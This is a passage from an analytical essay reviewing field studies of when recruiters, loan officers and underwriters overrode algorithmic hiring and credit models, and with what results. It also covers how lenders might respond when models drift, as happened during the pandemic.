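The managers at the service firms could draw on interviews, but a recruiter who screens résumés has only the document that the model also reads, and so has less reason to disagree with the model. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) tested such recruiters at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The paper is an unfinished draft with some results left blank, so its figures warrant some caution.

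The company trained a model on past applications to predict which applicants would pass its interviews and get an offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A computer randomly chose half of the 800 for an automatic interview. The usual human screeners, who did not know about the experiment, reviewed the other half.

The screeners would have rejected about 30% of the applicants the model favoured. Half of the 800 got interviews whatever the screeners thought, so Cowgill could estimate how those rejected applicants would have done. About 37% passed, and they were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the screeners liked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The interviewers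 did not know how the company had selected each candidate.

By a rough count, though, only 120 of these applicants got interviews and 40 took jobs, so the productivity result is based on a small sample.

The screeners had judged these applicants without seeing the model's recommendations, so they were disagreeing with the model rather than overriding it. Cowgill then told them what the model had recommended for the half of applicants who were getting an interview anyway, and asked whether they agreed. They agreed 85% of the time, compared with 60% when they judged blind. They also rated each applicant from 1 to 5. On their own, these ratings helped predict who would pass the interviews, but combining them with the model's score did not improve the prediction. Cowgill found no group of applicants for whom the screeners' judgement was a better guide than the model.

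### Candidates the company rarely hired

The model's advantage in Cowgill's experiment came from non-traditional applicants, such as people without a referral, an elite degree or previous experience. This is surprising because the model was trained on the company's own past decisions, which had disfavored such people.

Cowgill attributes this to inconsistency among the earlier screeners. They usually rejected applicants from little-known colleges but occasionally let one through, and the model could learn from how those interviews went. If the screeners had always rejected such applicants, the model would have had no interviews to learn from and would have repeated their prejudice. A company that always follows its model therefore loses a source of evidence about the people the model rejects. Exceptions at the service firms provided some of that evidence, because without them nobody would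 have known how long red applicants stay.

A company can also collect such evidence on purpose. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and nine out of ten interviews still ended without a hire. The study compared the recruiters' choices with those of two models. One picked the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The other also raised the scores of applicants whose estimated chances were more uncertain.

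Suppose both models give two applicants a 10% chance of being hired. The company has interviewed hundreds of people like the first, so the true figure is probably between 9% and 11%. It has interviewed very few like the second, whose chance could be from 2% to 18%. The exploring model picks the second applicant because her chance might be much higher than 10%. The result of her interview then improves the model's predictions about people like her.

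| Who chooses the interviewees | Share who are Black or Hispanic | Share eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. A recruiter who suspected that the ordinary model overlooked good applicants from these groups would have been right. But the recruiters were much worse than either model at choosing people the company would hire. Exploring led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model, but the company would have learned about kinds of applicants it had rarely interviewed.

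These figures are estimates from old records. No recruiter saw either model's scores, and most of the applicants the models would have chosen never had an interview. Li and colleagues estimated the missing results in several ways, one of which relied on the company having assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random. Applicants picked by strict screeners did no better than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners were not spotting talent beyond what the records showed.

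The study also counts applicants as good if the company hired them, so anyone the final interviewers rejected out of prejudice would count as low quality. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for only a few of the workers. Among them, the models' scores seemed to match later performance better than the recruiters' preferences did, but the evidence is thin.

A manager who makes an exception for an unusual candidate is doing by hand what the exploring model does systematically. Her company learns from the exception only if someone records the outcome and uses it to update the model.

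### Field studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer AI systems interview applicants as well as reading their résumés. Several recent field studies left the hiring decision to recruiters but give little evidence about what happens when a recruiter goes against the AI.

The largest study, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 18% more of them started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. The extra hires therefore seem to have been about as likely to last a month as the others.

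Jabarian and Henkel found no drop in productivity either, although *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, points out that only some of the hires had performance records. In their experiment, the AI gathered information for recruiters to judge. The experiment compared two kinds of interviewer, so it does not measure how well recruiters did when they overruled a recommendation.

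*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring that. The researchers gave two groups of recruiters the résumés of applicants for junior technical jobs, with a score for how well each résumé matched the job. One group also received a report on each applicant's interview with an AI. A hiring manager who did not know which group had chosen each finalist passed 46% of those picked with the report and 29% of those picked without it. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

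The recruiters who had the report made better choices than the other group, even though they chose people with lower résumé scores. This suggests that departing from a score can lead to better choices when the person deciding has good information that the score leaves out. For example, in a second experiment, about a fifth of the people who took the AI interview had listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no sign of it in the interview. But the extra information came from another automated system with its own ratings, so the recruiters may mostly have replaced one score with another. Two of the four researchers were affiliated with micro1, which developed the interviewing system, and the study did not measure how people performed once hired.

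In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI used only the transcripts. A year later, applicants whom the AI had scored one standard deviation higher were about 9.5 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. The recruiters' scores were only weakly predictive, perhaps partly because recruiters let an applicant's first answer influence how they scored the rest.

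However, being hired does not mean that an applicant would do the job well. Most Fortune 100 companies use the platform that supplies the AI tool, so some applicants may have been hired by employers who relied on the same scores. In that case, the AI would have been partly predicting the effect of its own scores. The recruiters also never saw those scores, so the study cannot show whether they would have known when to override them.

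Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, decide for each job whether to look at an algorithm's list of candidates, then accept or reject the people on it and search for others themselves. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines gender bias in their choices rather than the candidates' job performance. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua used an experiment with 181 recruiters to study a different question, whether better AI makes people less careful.

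In none of these studies did researchers track people hired against an AI's recommendation to see how well they did the job.

### Skilled jobs

Hoffman and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to skilled work. The workers they studied did one simple task and did not work in teams. A manager hiring an engineer for her own team may learn more from an interview, and working with the person afterwards gives her a chance to notice her mistakes. The researchers cite two studies in which expert judgement added something in skilled settings, but these covered managers' performance reviews and the review of scientific proposals, not hiring.

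Cowgill and Li et al. both studied skilled jobs, but their screeners had only read résumés. Their results give some reason to stop screeners from rejecting applicants the model favours. They are a poor guide for an employer whose manager wants to hire a low-scoring engineer after interviewing her or watching her solve a real problem.

Few employers could settle the question alone. Suppose 70% of the engineers a company hires on the model's recommendation turn out well, but only 60% of those hired as exceptions do. The company would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it hires 100 engineers a year and ten are exceptions, it would take 35 years to hire 350 exceptions. Employers would have to pool their records, as the service firms did through the vendor of their test, and agree on what counts as turning out well.

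## What happened when loan officers overrode the model

Lenders learn how their overrides turned out sooner than employers do, because they usually make more loans in a year than a firm makes hires, and some borrowers fall behind within weeks. Lenders can also override only part of a model's recommendation. An officer may agree that an applicant should get a loan but lend twice the recommended amount or charge a lower interest rate. Many of the overrides that researchers have studied are of this kind.

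### A slider for suppliers

A manufacturer that lets a shop pay for goods after delivery is lending to the shop. Suppliers who lend this way can join Credit2B, a network that pools its members' payment records. Credit2B uses a neural network to estimate how likely each customer is to pay on time, then turns the estimate into a score and a recommended credit line.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 of these suppliers. At the end of November 2018, about half of them, chosen at random, got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended credit line, and they could drag it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive" if they had information of their own about the customer. The other suppliers still saw a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

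Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the recommendation, within limits set by their employers, and their loans differed from it by about 51% on average. But many needed Credit2B's report to get a loan approved, and the slider let them change the figure in that report. After the slider was released, the average difference grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers who had it than among those who didn't. The experiment therefore compares suppliers who had more discretion with suppliers who had less, and can't show how they would do with none.

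Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Even so, over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the other group's, and the chance of a debt going to a collection agency also fell more.

### Customers the model knew little about

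The improvement came mainly from lending to private companies with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. These companies accounted for about a tenth of the private-company loan records that Costello and colleagues used to study the slider's effect on lending. Suppliers did about as well without the slider when lending to listed companies or to private companies on social media.

Costello and colleagues think models can now gather some of the information that lenders used to get only through a personal relationship. They may be right, but suppliers with the slider also changed their lending by only 7 percentage points for private companies on social media, compared with 19 for those without accounts, so the suppliers' judgement had less chance to help or do harm when a company was on social media.

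Some suppliers kept notes that suggest what they knew about their customers. One note reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." In another, a supplier relays an email from a customer's employee, who says the company often asks him to wait a week before cashing his paycheck but will pay its suppliers eventually. In the past year, suppliers had commented at least once on 18% of the customers for whom they departed a lot from the recommendation, and on 6% of those for whom they departed little.

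Suppliers also used their discretion more with newer customers than with long-standing ones. They told the researchers that they look into a customer most closely at the start, when the model has few payments to learn from. This slightly weakens the case for giving much weight to the baker's ten years at the branch. But payments improved for both groups, with no reliable difference between them.

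### Customers that other suppliers wanted

The slider seems to have done harm when suppliers were competing for a customer. Late payments got worse among customers with more than the median number of suppliers, although the difference could be due to chance. The suppliers raised these customers' credit lines more often than they cut them.

They may have had a good reason, because a model trained only to predict late payment doesn't account for the profit on the sale. Suppose a supplier charges 1,000 for goods that cost it 700. It gains 300 if the customer pays and loses 700 if the customer doesn't, so it breaks even when 30% of such customers default. The bank in the earlier examples breaks even at 10%.

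Orders rose more for suppliers with the slider. Costello and colleagues estimate the difference at 68%, with a margin of error from almost nothing to more than double. Their data showed only each supplier's total orders, so they couldn't check whether the extra orders came from the customers that suppliers were competing for.

The main result also needs some caution. The researchers chose which groups of customers to compare without registering a plan in advance, although a later automated search picked out similar groups. They measured how payments changed after December among the customers each supplier was then lending to. Customers often do better after a bad month, whoever lends to them, so suppliers who moved credit to weaker customers could have seen payments improve without any skill. Costello also sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

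### A lender that brought its officers back

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. By then a cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover the expected losses. The model was rejecting so many applicants that it held back the company's growth, so the company hired new officers to make the final decisions.

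Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then spends about half an hour online with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the study. The officers also offered more generous terms than the model did. Their average credit line was about 162,000 yuan at 14.5% interest for 25 months, while the model recommended about 127,000 yuan at 18.2% for 17 months.

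The officers made so many low-side overrides that these were hardly exceptions. The company wanted to approve more loans, and bringing back officers had much the same effect as lowering the cut-off. The officers may have chosen better applicants from among those rejected than a lower cut-off would have admitted, but the study did not include that comparison.

### Why the average changed sign

Chen and colleagues measure an officer's contribution as the profit on the loan minus the profit the model's terms would have earned, divided by the amount borrowed. In their December 2025 draft, the average contribution was about −0.5%. In the April 2026 draft it was +0.2%, and the officers did better than the model on 57% of loans.

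The lender recorded the actual profit, but nobody made a loan on the model's terms, so the researchers had to estimate what that loan would have earned. In their example, the model recommends a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approves 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrows 100,000, half of the line. The researchers assume that the customer would also have borrowed half of the smaller line and repaid it at the same pace. The actual loan earned 5,933 yuan and the hypothetical one 3,491, so they credit the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the actual loan.

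But the officer's loan earned 5.9% of the money lent, while the model's would have earned 7%. The officer does better only because the calculation assumes the lender had no other profitable use for the extra 50,000 yuan the officer lent. A lender short of funds would prefer the model's terms.

The comparison also needs an interest rate for loans that the model would have refused. The December draft used the rate that the model had suggested even while recommending refusal. The April draft assumes that the lender would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average rate. This lowers the average hypothetical rate across all the loans from 18.2% to 16.4%, which makes the model look less profitable. The new assumption probably explains most of the change from a negative average to a positive one.

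Miao Liu of Boston College is more troubled by Chen and colleagues' assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the model's. Liu points out that this treats the model's recommended terms as if they had no bearing on the risk of default, which the model is supposed to predict. Liu's earlier study, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020), found that machine learning was much better than loan officers at processing hard information.

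If lending more never makes default more likely, larger loans will usually look better. Loan size alone explained about 37% of the variation in the officers' measured contribution, and interest rates about 4%. Once the researchers controlled for loan size, interest rate and term, it made no difference whether the officer had overridden a refusal.

In slides from May 2026, Chen and colleagues reply that their assumption is more plausible when the risk of default is low, and that their results hold when they leave out loans that defaulted. But the defaulted loans include those where an officer's generosity did the most damage.

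This lender also recovers the principal on nearly all its loans, sometimes by contacting a late borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. A generous loan therefore costs it less than it would a lender that has to write off bad debts. The profit figures don't include the burden on the borrower.

### When the officers did better or worse

Chen and colleagues focused more on when officers added or lost value than on the average. The table shows how much the officers' contribution in each circumstance differed from their contribution on other loans, in yuan per 100,000 borrowed. The last two columns split the year at July 1, when the company changed how it evaluated officers.

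| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that the family would support the borrower | +460 | +204 | +787 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 | +404 | +483 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +219 | +267 | +154 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −998 | −1,569 | −306 |
| Officer was behind colleagues' usual pace that day | −700 | −597 | −937 |
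| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had already processed | −481 | −353 | −737 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −233 | −1 | −603 |

The officers' notes contain soft information that a model can easily miss. For example, one officer noted that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. Officers did worse with borrowers from their own province, which suggests favouritism, although the shared background could have helped them learn about those borrowers. The company deliberately added to the pressure on officers to keep up with colleagues by putting up a large screen in the meeting room that showed everyone's approvals in real time.

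Chen and colleagues treat document requests and loans from other lenders as signs of algorithm aversion. They reason that the model is better at handling complicated debts, so an officer who still changes its terms is trusting it too little. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But borrowers with several debts may be hard to judge, and an officer may have a good reason to recheck a bank statement. When the researchers considered all the circumstances together, the effect of document requests was small enough to be due to chance.

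Even together, these circumstances explain only about 3% of the variation between loans, so they would be of little use for predicting which overrides will lose money. They may still help a company decide how to organise its officers' work.

The study covers only approved loans because, according to the company, Chinese privacy law prevents it from keeping information about rejected applicants. If an officer hears about a helpful son but refuses the loan anyway, the data omit the case. Liu thinks this probably makes soft information look more valuable than it is. The harm from favouritism may be greater than measured, because the missing refusals probably came from stricter officers. The estimate for algorithm aversion could be too high or too low, because officers who distrust the model might approve applicants it rejects or reject applicants it approves, and the data include only the approvals.

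Liu suggests relying more on what the lender observed, such as how many days late each borrower paid. The researchers could also use the model's risk scores to compare applicants it narrowly approved with those it narrowly rejected.

### Paying officers for loan quality

In the first half of 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated the officers. From July 1, it gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months.

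After the change, officers did almost as well with borrowers from their own province as with others. Notes about family support and business prospects were both associated with a larger contribution than before. An officer whose pay depends on defaults has a reason to check whether a borrower's son will really help pay the interest.

Other problems got worse. Officers did worse when they were behind their colleagues and at peak hours, although peak hours had made no difference in the first half of the year. The company still counted approvals and now wanted careful decisions as well, so officers may have had more work in the same time. They also did worse with borrowers who had other loans. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the model once they had more at stake.

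The company changed everyone's evaluation at once, so there was no comparison group. At about the same time, it separated the lending department from the department that recruits borrowers, which could also have reduced the pressure to approve weak loans. The researchers left out loans that customers had not finished repaying, which probably removed more from the second half of the year than from the first.

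### When the model's reasons conflict

The suppliers and the Zhejiang officers could learn things the model didn't know. A reviewer with no soft information may still notice that a recommendation makes little sense.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by either alone, though the size of the gain depended on these conditions.

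People were more likely to disagree with the algorithm when its reasons seemed to contradict each other, and these disagreements were more likely to be right. Suppose a model recommends refusing a shopkeeper a loan and lists low income as the main reason, but also lists a large monthly surplus in her favour. One of the figures may be wrong, or the model may work poorly for an unusual business like hers. A reviewer can see that the case needs another look without having met her.

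Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a few cases in which people corrected its mistakes. Showing people the algorithm's reasons did not make them disagree with it much more often, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. They approved more good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, without a significant increase in bad loans, and these approvals accounted for most of the benefit.

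Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as the break-even test would predict if people went on from clear mistakes to doubtful ones.

Wang and colleagues also found that differences in how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better joint decisions. A bank therefore can't expect better decisions just from hiring reviewers who assess applicants differently from its model.

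A lender could use this finding and still limit reviewers' discretion by allowing overrides only when software detects that the model's main reasons conflict. Wang and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would miss cases in which the model's reasons are consistent but wrong.

### Random reviews at LendingClub

LendingClub was a US platform where people could lend to one another, with an algorithm that set each borrower's interest rate. It also picked some borrowers at random for verification, which gave a person the chance to review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) used LendingClub's data from 2007 to 2020 to compare borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, some reviewed by a person and some not.

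Borrowers reviewed by a person paid higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict who would default, even after the researchers controlled for the rate the algorithm had set. So the reviewers seem to have noticed risks that the algorithm missed.

However, a higher interest rate can itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate the two explanations. They concluded that the link between the adjustments and defaults came mainly from risks the reviewers had noticed, not from the higher rates.

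They think the reviewers had the same information as the algorithm and interpreted it differently. But a person who verifies an application may learn something new, such as that the borrower's payslips don't match the income on the form. In that case, correcting the input might have worked as well as overriding the model. The comparison also depends on LendingClub having chosen borrowers for verification at random. If it verified some borrowers because they looked suspicious for reasons not in the data, those borrowers would have been riskier anyway.

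Even if the reviewers correctly identified the riskier borrowers, they may have charged them too much. Woo and colleagues think this is possible because reviewers may raise rates as a precaution when they worry about being blamed for bad loans or are unsure about the algorithm.

### Conditions that recur

People tended to depart from the model in whichever direction suited them. Suppliers who wanted sales gave more credit to customers they were competing for. The Zhejiang officers, whose company counted approvals, lent more at lower rates. The LendingClub reviewers, who may have worried about being blamed for defaults, raised rates. Before a lender decides whether its officers are too generous or too strict, it should look at what they gain from each kind of decision.

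Removing the power to override would not change those incentives, and officers paid by volume may manipulate the model's inputs instead, as they did in Berg and colleagues' study. The Zhejiang company's experience suggests that counting defaults can reduce favouritism, but it won't give tired officers more time.

Soft information is most useful when the model has little data. An officer's knowledge of a small company might justify an override now but add nothing once the model starts using the company's bank transactions. A lender should therefore review the permitted reasons for overrides whenever it changes the model.

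A lender also has to give officers enough time to learn about the applicant. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* describes how busy loan officers use prominent socioeconomic labels to decide how much attention each borrower gets. In Zhejiang, officers did worse at peak hours even though they normally met every applicant. If officers don't have time for a proper conversation on a busy day, the lender could let them postpone the override until the next morning.

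## Human and automated underwriting compared, before and after the pandemic

The officers in Zhejiang could see the model's recommendation before they decided. Starting in 2013, a large US car lender instead sent each loan application at random either to a human underwriter or to an automated system that made the whole decision. This separation makes it easier to tell how well each works alone.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared the roughly 140,000 loans that resulted. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Both figures are relative. The underwriters' loans earned 26.4% on the money invested, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. About 23.5% of the underwriters' loans defaulted, and the machine's rate was 1.6 points lower. (These were borrowers with weak credit, who paid about 19% interest.)

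Borrowers were still repaying about 40% of the loans when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit. Among the roughly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their original term, the machine's lead was 2.5 points, close to the overall figure. The data also leave out rejected applicants. In a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) wished they had been included, to confirm that the people and the machine had received similar applications.

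### Why the underwriters did worse

Pay is one of two explanations that Jansen and colleagues give. The lender bids against others for loans that car dealers arrange, so an underwriter who offers a lower interest rate wins more business. According to Indarte, underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. Their interest rates were about 0.44 percentage points lower than the machine's.

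The effect was largest just below one of the lender's limits. To lend a high-risk borrower more than 125% of a car's value, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. Jansen and colleagues found that the underwriters' loans bunched just under this limit. On those loans, the underwriters' rates were a further 0.27 points below the machine's, and the machine's profit advantage grew from 2.3 points to 7.5.

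The other explanation is that people struggle to combine many facts. The study used earlier loans to identify the kinds of loan whose outcomes were hard to predict. People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse as the loans got harder. The machine's lead was about 4.2 points for borrowers with both a low credit score and high debt relative to their income, compared with 1.8 for everyone else.

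The two explanations are hard to separate. Indarte asks whether complicated loans are also easier to manipulate, in which case pay could account for some of the gap on those loans too. The underwriters also used a cruder method than the machine, which put the same kinds of facts into an equation. Under the lender's guidelines, they had to sort borrowers into risk tiers and charge everyone in a tier the same rate, so some of what looks like poor judgement may be due to the guidelines.

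The underwriters in this experiment never saw the machine's decision, so they had no chance to override it. The results are still a good reason not to hand an application to a person just because it is difficult.

### What officers did with the facts in the file

Liu's 2022 study of a Chinese lender looks more closely at how officers use a borrower's file. It covers more than 30,000 small-business loans from 2011 to 2015. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, so officers mainly decided how much to lend. They had 70 recorded facts about each borrower and some photographs, and could telephone the borrower, relatives or co-workers.

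Liu trained a machine learning model to predict repayment and then simulated reallocating each month's loans. The borrower the model rated safest got the largest loan, the next safest got the second largest, and so on, though nobody got more than they had asked for. The reallocated loans would have earned 21.5% on the money lent, compared with 15.6% under the loan officers' allocation. The simulation assumes that changing the size of a loan affects repayment in the same way for every borrower.

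A plain linear model would have earned only 13.5%, less than the officers, which is surprising because Dawes's crude formulas beat the experts. But these officers could get more information by phone, and the linear model missed combinations of facts, such as a level of education that matters in one industry but not in another. A lender therefore has to check that its own model beats its officers before telling them to follow it.

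The officers relied on between 25 and 56 pieces of recorded information, while 147 were useful to the machine learning model. The officers also tended to overreact to a single very bad accounting figure and rank the borrower too low, and the more experienced officers were no better. About 28% of borrowers who defaulted had at least one figure among the worst 5%, but so did 16% of those who repaid. By Bayes' rule, such a figure should raise a 10% chance of default to only about 16%.

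The same alarming figures also led officers to ask useful questions, and officers spent 13% more time on these borrowers. Liu used the part of officers' decisions that the recorded facts couldn't explain to estimate what they had learned outside the file. This part predicted repayment better when there was an alarming figure. So officers misjudged how much a sudden drop in cash flow mattered but were good at finding out why it had happened. A lender could use the model to weigh the drop, have the officer call the borrower about it, and allow an override only if the officer learns something new.

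### Car loans after the pandemic began

Both studies cover fairly ordinary times. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, examined what happened to automated lending when COVID-19 arrived, using US car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Lenders that bundle car loans into publicly sold securities must report each loan to the regulator, including whether a person or an automated system approved it.

Lenders usually have people review different kinds of applications from the ones they automate, so comparing all human-reviewed loans with all automated ones would be misleading. Khoei found two lenders, Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, whose use of automation jumped at particular credit scores. At Nissan, the automated share was 16 percentage points higher just above a score of 720 than just below it. A borrower with a score of 722 is much like one with 718, so if defaults also jump at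 720, the likely reason is the change in the share of decisions that were automated.

Before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference between automated and manual loans near these thresholds. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely than manual ones to default within 12 months and 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within 36 months.

Khoei thinks the models went on applying patterns from before the pandemic while the underwriters became more careful. Automated loans became larger, relative to the value of the car, than manual ones. Underwriters may have realised that government relief and paused payments were inflating people's credit scores, or guessed which industries would lay off workers, but the data don't include their reasons. Interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to those on manual loans, which may have made the automated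 loans harder to repay.

### How large the effect was

The figure of 14.3 points is doubtful. Only 2.7% of the loans near the thresholds defaulted within 36 months. Earlier loans defaulted at a higher rate than that, so the rate for loans made after the pandemic began must have been lower. The automated systems handled about a third of the loans. If every later automated loan had been 14 points likelier to default than a manual one, nearly 5% of later loans would have defaulted even if every manual borrower had repaid. At most, the estimate describes the smaller group of borrowers whose treatment depended on which side of a threshold they fell.

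The estimate is also imprecise, because the method divides one small difference by another. Suppose the automated share is 6 points higher just above a threshold, and defaults are 0.6 points higher than the scores alone would predict. If automation caused all the extra defaults, it raised the default risk by 10 points for the 6% of borrowers it affected. An error of 0.3 points in the default rate would change that estimate by 5 points. Khoei's margin of error runs from about 2.5 points to 26.

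The thresholds lie between 660 and 720, so they provide little evidence about the riskiest borrowers. Khoei provides evidence about them by comparing about 4.5 million loans from fully automated lenders and from lenders that also used human underwriters. After the pandemic began, the 36-month default rate at the fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the others. Over 12 months, the relative rise was concentrated among borrowers with low credit scores.

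But the two kinds of lender already differed greatly before the pandemic, when 2.2% of loans at the fully automated lenders defaulted within 36 months, compared with 8.3% at the mixed ones. Defaults then fell across the sample. If they had halved everywhere, the rate would have dropped by about 1 percentage point at the automated lenders and 4 at the mixed ones, so this comparison would show a relative rise of 3 points at the automated lenders even if their models had worked perfectly. Khoei adjusted for borrowers' scores and incomes in each period, which should remove some of this problem, but probably not all.

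The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because both comparisons show the same direction and the gap near the thresholds later narrowed, as it would if lenders had updated their models. As with the earlier car loans, though, the manual decisions were not overrides. Lenders that use both methods pass an application to an analyst when the automated system can't reach a decision, and the analyst judges it without seeing everything the system's recommendation was based on.

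### What lenders did in 2020

In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% said the pandemic had made their machine learning models perform worse. According to *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), the likely cause was the upheaval in unemployment and mortgage payments, and banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well. The survey covered every use of machine learning, not just lending, and classed the effect only as small or large. The Bank's follow-up, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), called for more continuous monitoring of models.

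*Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) studies a platform where online lenders made loans to small businesses using only hard information. Demand for loans doubled in March 2020, but most lenders cut back sharply or stopped lending, probably because they feared their models no longer fitted the economy. An earlier version of the paper emphasised a shortage of funds instead, and both may have played a part. Stopping protected the lenders' money, but sound businesses lost access to credit along with weak ones.

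### One applicant or all of them

If Khoei's explanation is right, the underwriters knew that credit scores had begun to overstate borrowers' creditworthiness. This was true of thousands of borrowers, and underwriters could know it without meeting any of them. Nissan or Volkswagen could have made the same correction to every automated loan. The pandemic therefore strongly supports having people in charge of the model, but gives less support to letting each of them override it case by case.

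In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but he has broken his leg, which justifies overriding the prediction for him. If the cinema had burned down instead, the formula would have been wrong about everybody in town, and it would make no sense to correct it one person at a time.

| What has changed | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| A fact about one applicant | Override the recommendation |
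| The risk at every score, by about the same proportion | Move the cut-off |
| The risk for one recognisable group | Make a temporary rule |
| Which facts predict repayment | Retrain the model |

Suppose applicants who score 650 have a 10% chance of default, and the odds of default halve with every 40 points above that. A recession then doubles everyone's odds. The chance of default at 650 rises to about 18%, and the lender can return to a 10% chance for applicants at the cut-off by raising it from 650 to 690.

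Moving the cut-off works badly if the damage is confined to one trade. Suppose restaurants close, and the chance of default among restaurant workers who score 690 rises from 5% to 20%. With the earlier figures of 500 earned on a good loan and 4,500 lost on a default, each of these loans now loses 500 on average. The lender gets 400 such applications, and its software approves 300 before an officer sees them. Even if officers refuse the other 100, the lender loses 150,000. A temporary rule that sends all 400 to an officer would give the lender a chance to avoid that loss. The officer could still approve applicants whose own circumstances make default less likely, such as a cook who has just signed a contract with a hospital kitchen.

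Retraining a model requires new outcomes, and a lender can't confirm until April 2021 that a loan made in April 2020 has gone 12 months without a default. Until then, someone has to guess. If a guess applies to every restaurant worker, whoever sets the lender's policy should make it and give it an expiry date.

Officers may spot the trouble weeks before that person does. It would be reasonable to let them hold or refuse the affected applications straight away, provided they report the reason the same day so the lender can decide about the rest.

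### When overrides cluster

Those reports can reveal a fault that no single file would. Suppose officers normally refuse 2% of applicants who score above the cut-off. One month they refuse 30 of the 60 hotel workers who passed, instead of the usual one or so, but still only 2% of the other applicants who passed.

The lender should then find out who made the 30 refusals. If one officer made 28 of them, the problem may be that officer. If a dozen officers at different branches gave the same reason without consulting each other, the model is more likely to be missing something.

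A dozen officers can all make the same mistake because they read the same news. In the spring of 2020, an officer could reasonably have expected many defaults, but in Khoei's data, loans made before the pandemic defaulted more often than those made after it began. Relief payments and more careful lending may both have reduced defaults. A cluster of overrides is a reason to investigate, but the lender needs repayment records before it can conclude that the officers were right.

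The 30 hotel workers who were refused have no repayment records, so the lender can learn only from the 30 who got loans. If several of them miss payments in the first three months while other borrowers with the same scores pay on time, the lender has some evidence for a temporary rule long before the loans default. If they pay as usual, the lender should tell its officers to go back to following the score for hotel workers.

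A fully automated lender has no underwriters whose disagreement with the model could serve as a warning. It has to watch early missed payments more closely, broken down by occupation and region, but these appear only after it has made the loans.

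## Whether overrides narrow or widen gaps between groups

Suppose 12% of all applicants who score 640 default, but only 6% of recent immigrants with that score do, because the model lowers scores for short US credit records. A loan officer who notices this can approve immigrants whom the model wrongly rejects, which narrows the gap in approvals and earns the lender money. Another officer could widen the gap by using the same power to favor applicants who remind her of herself and look for reasons to doubt everyone else.

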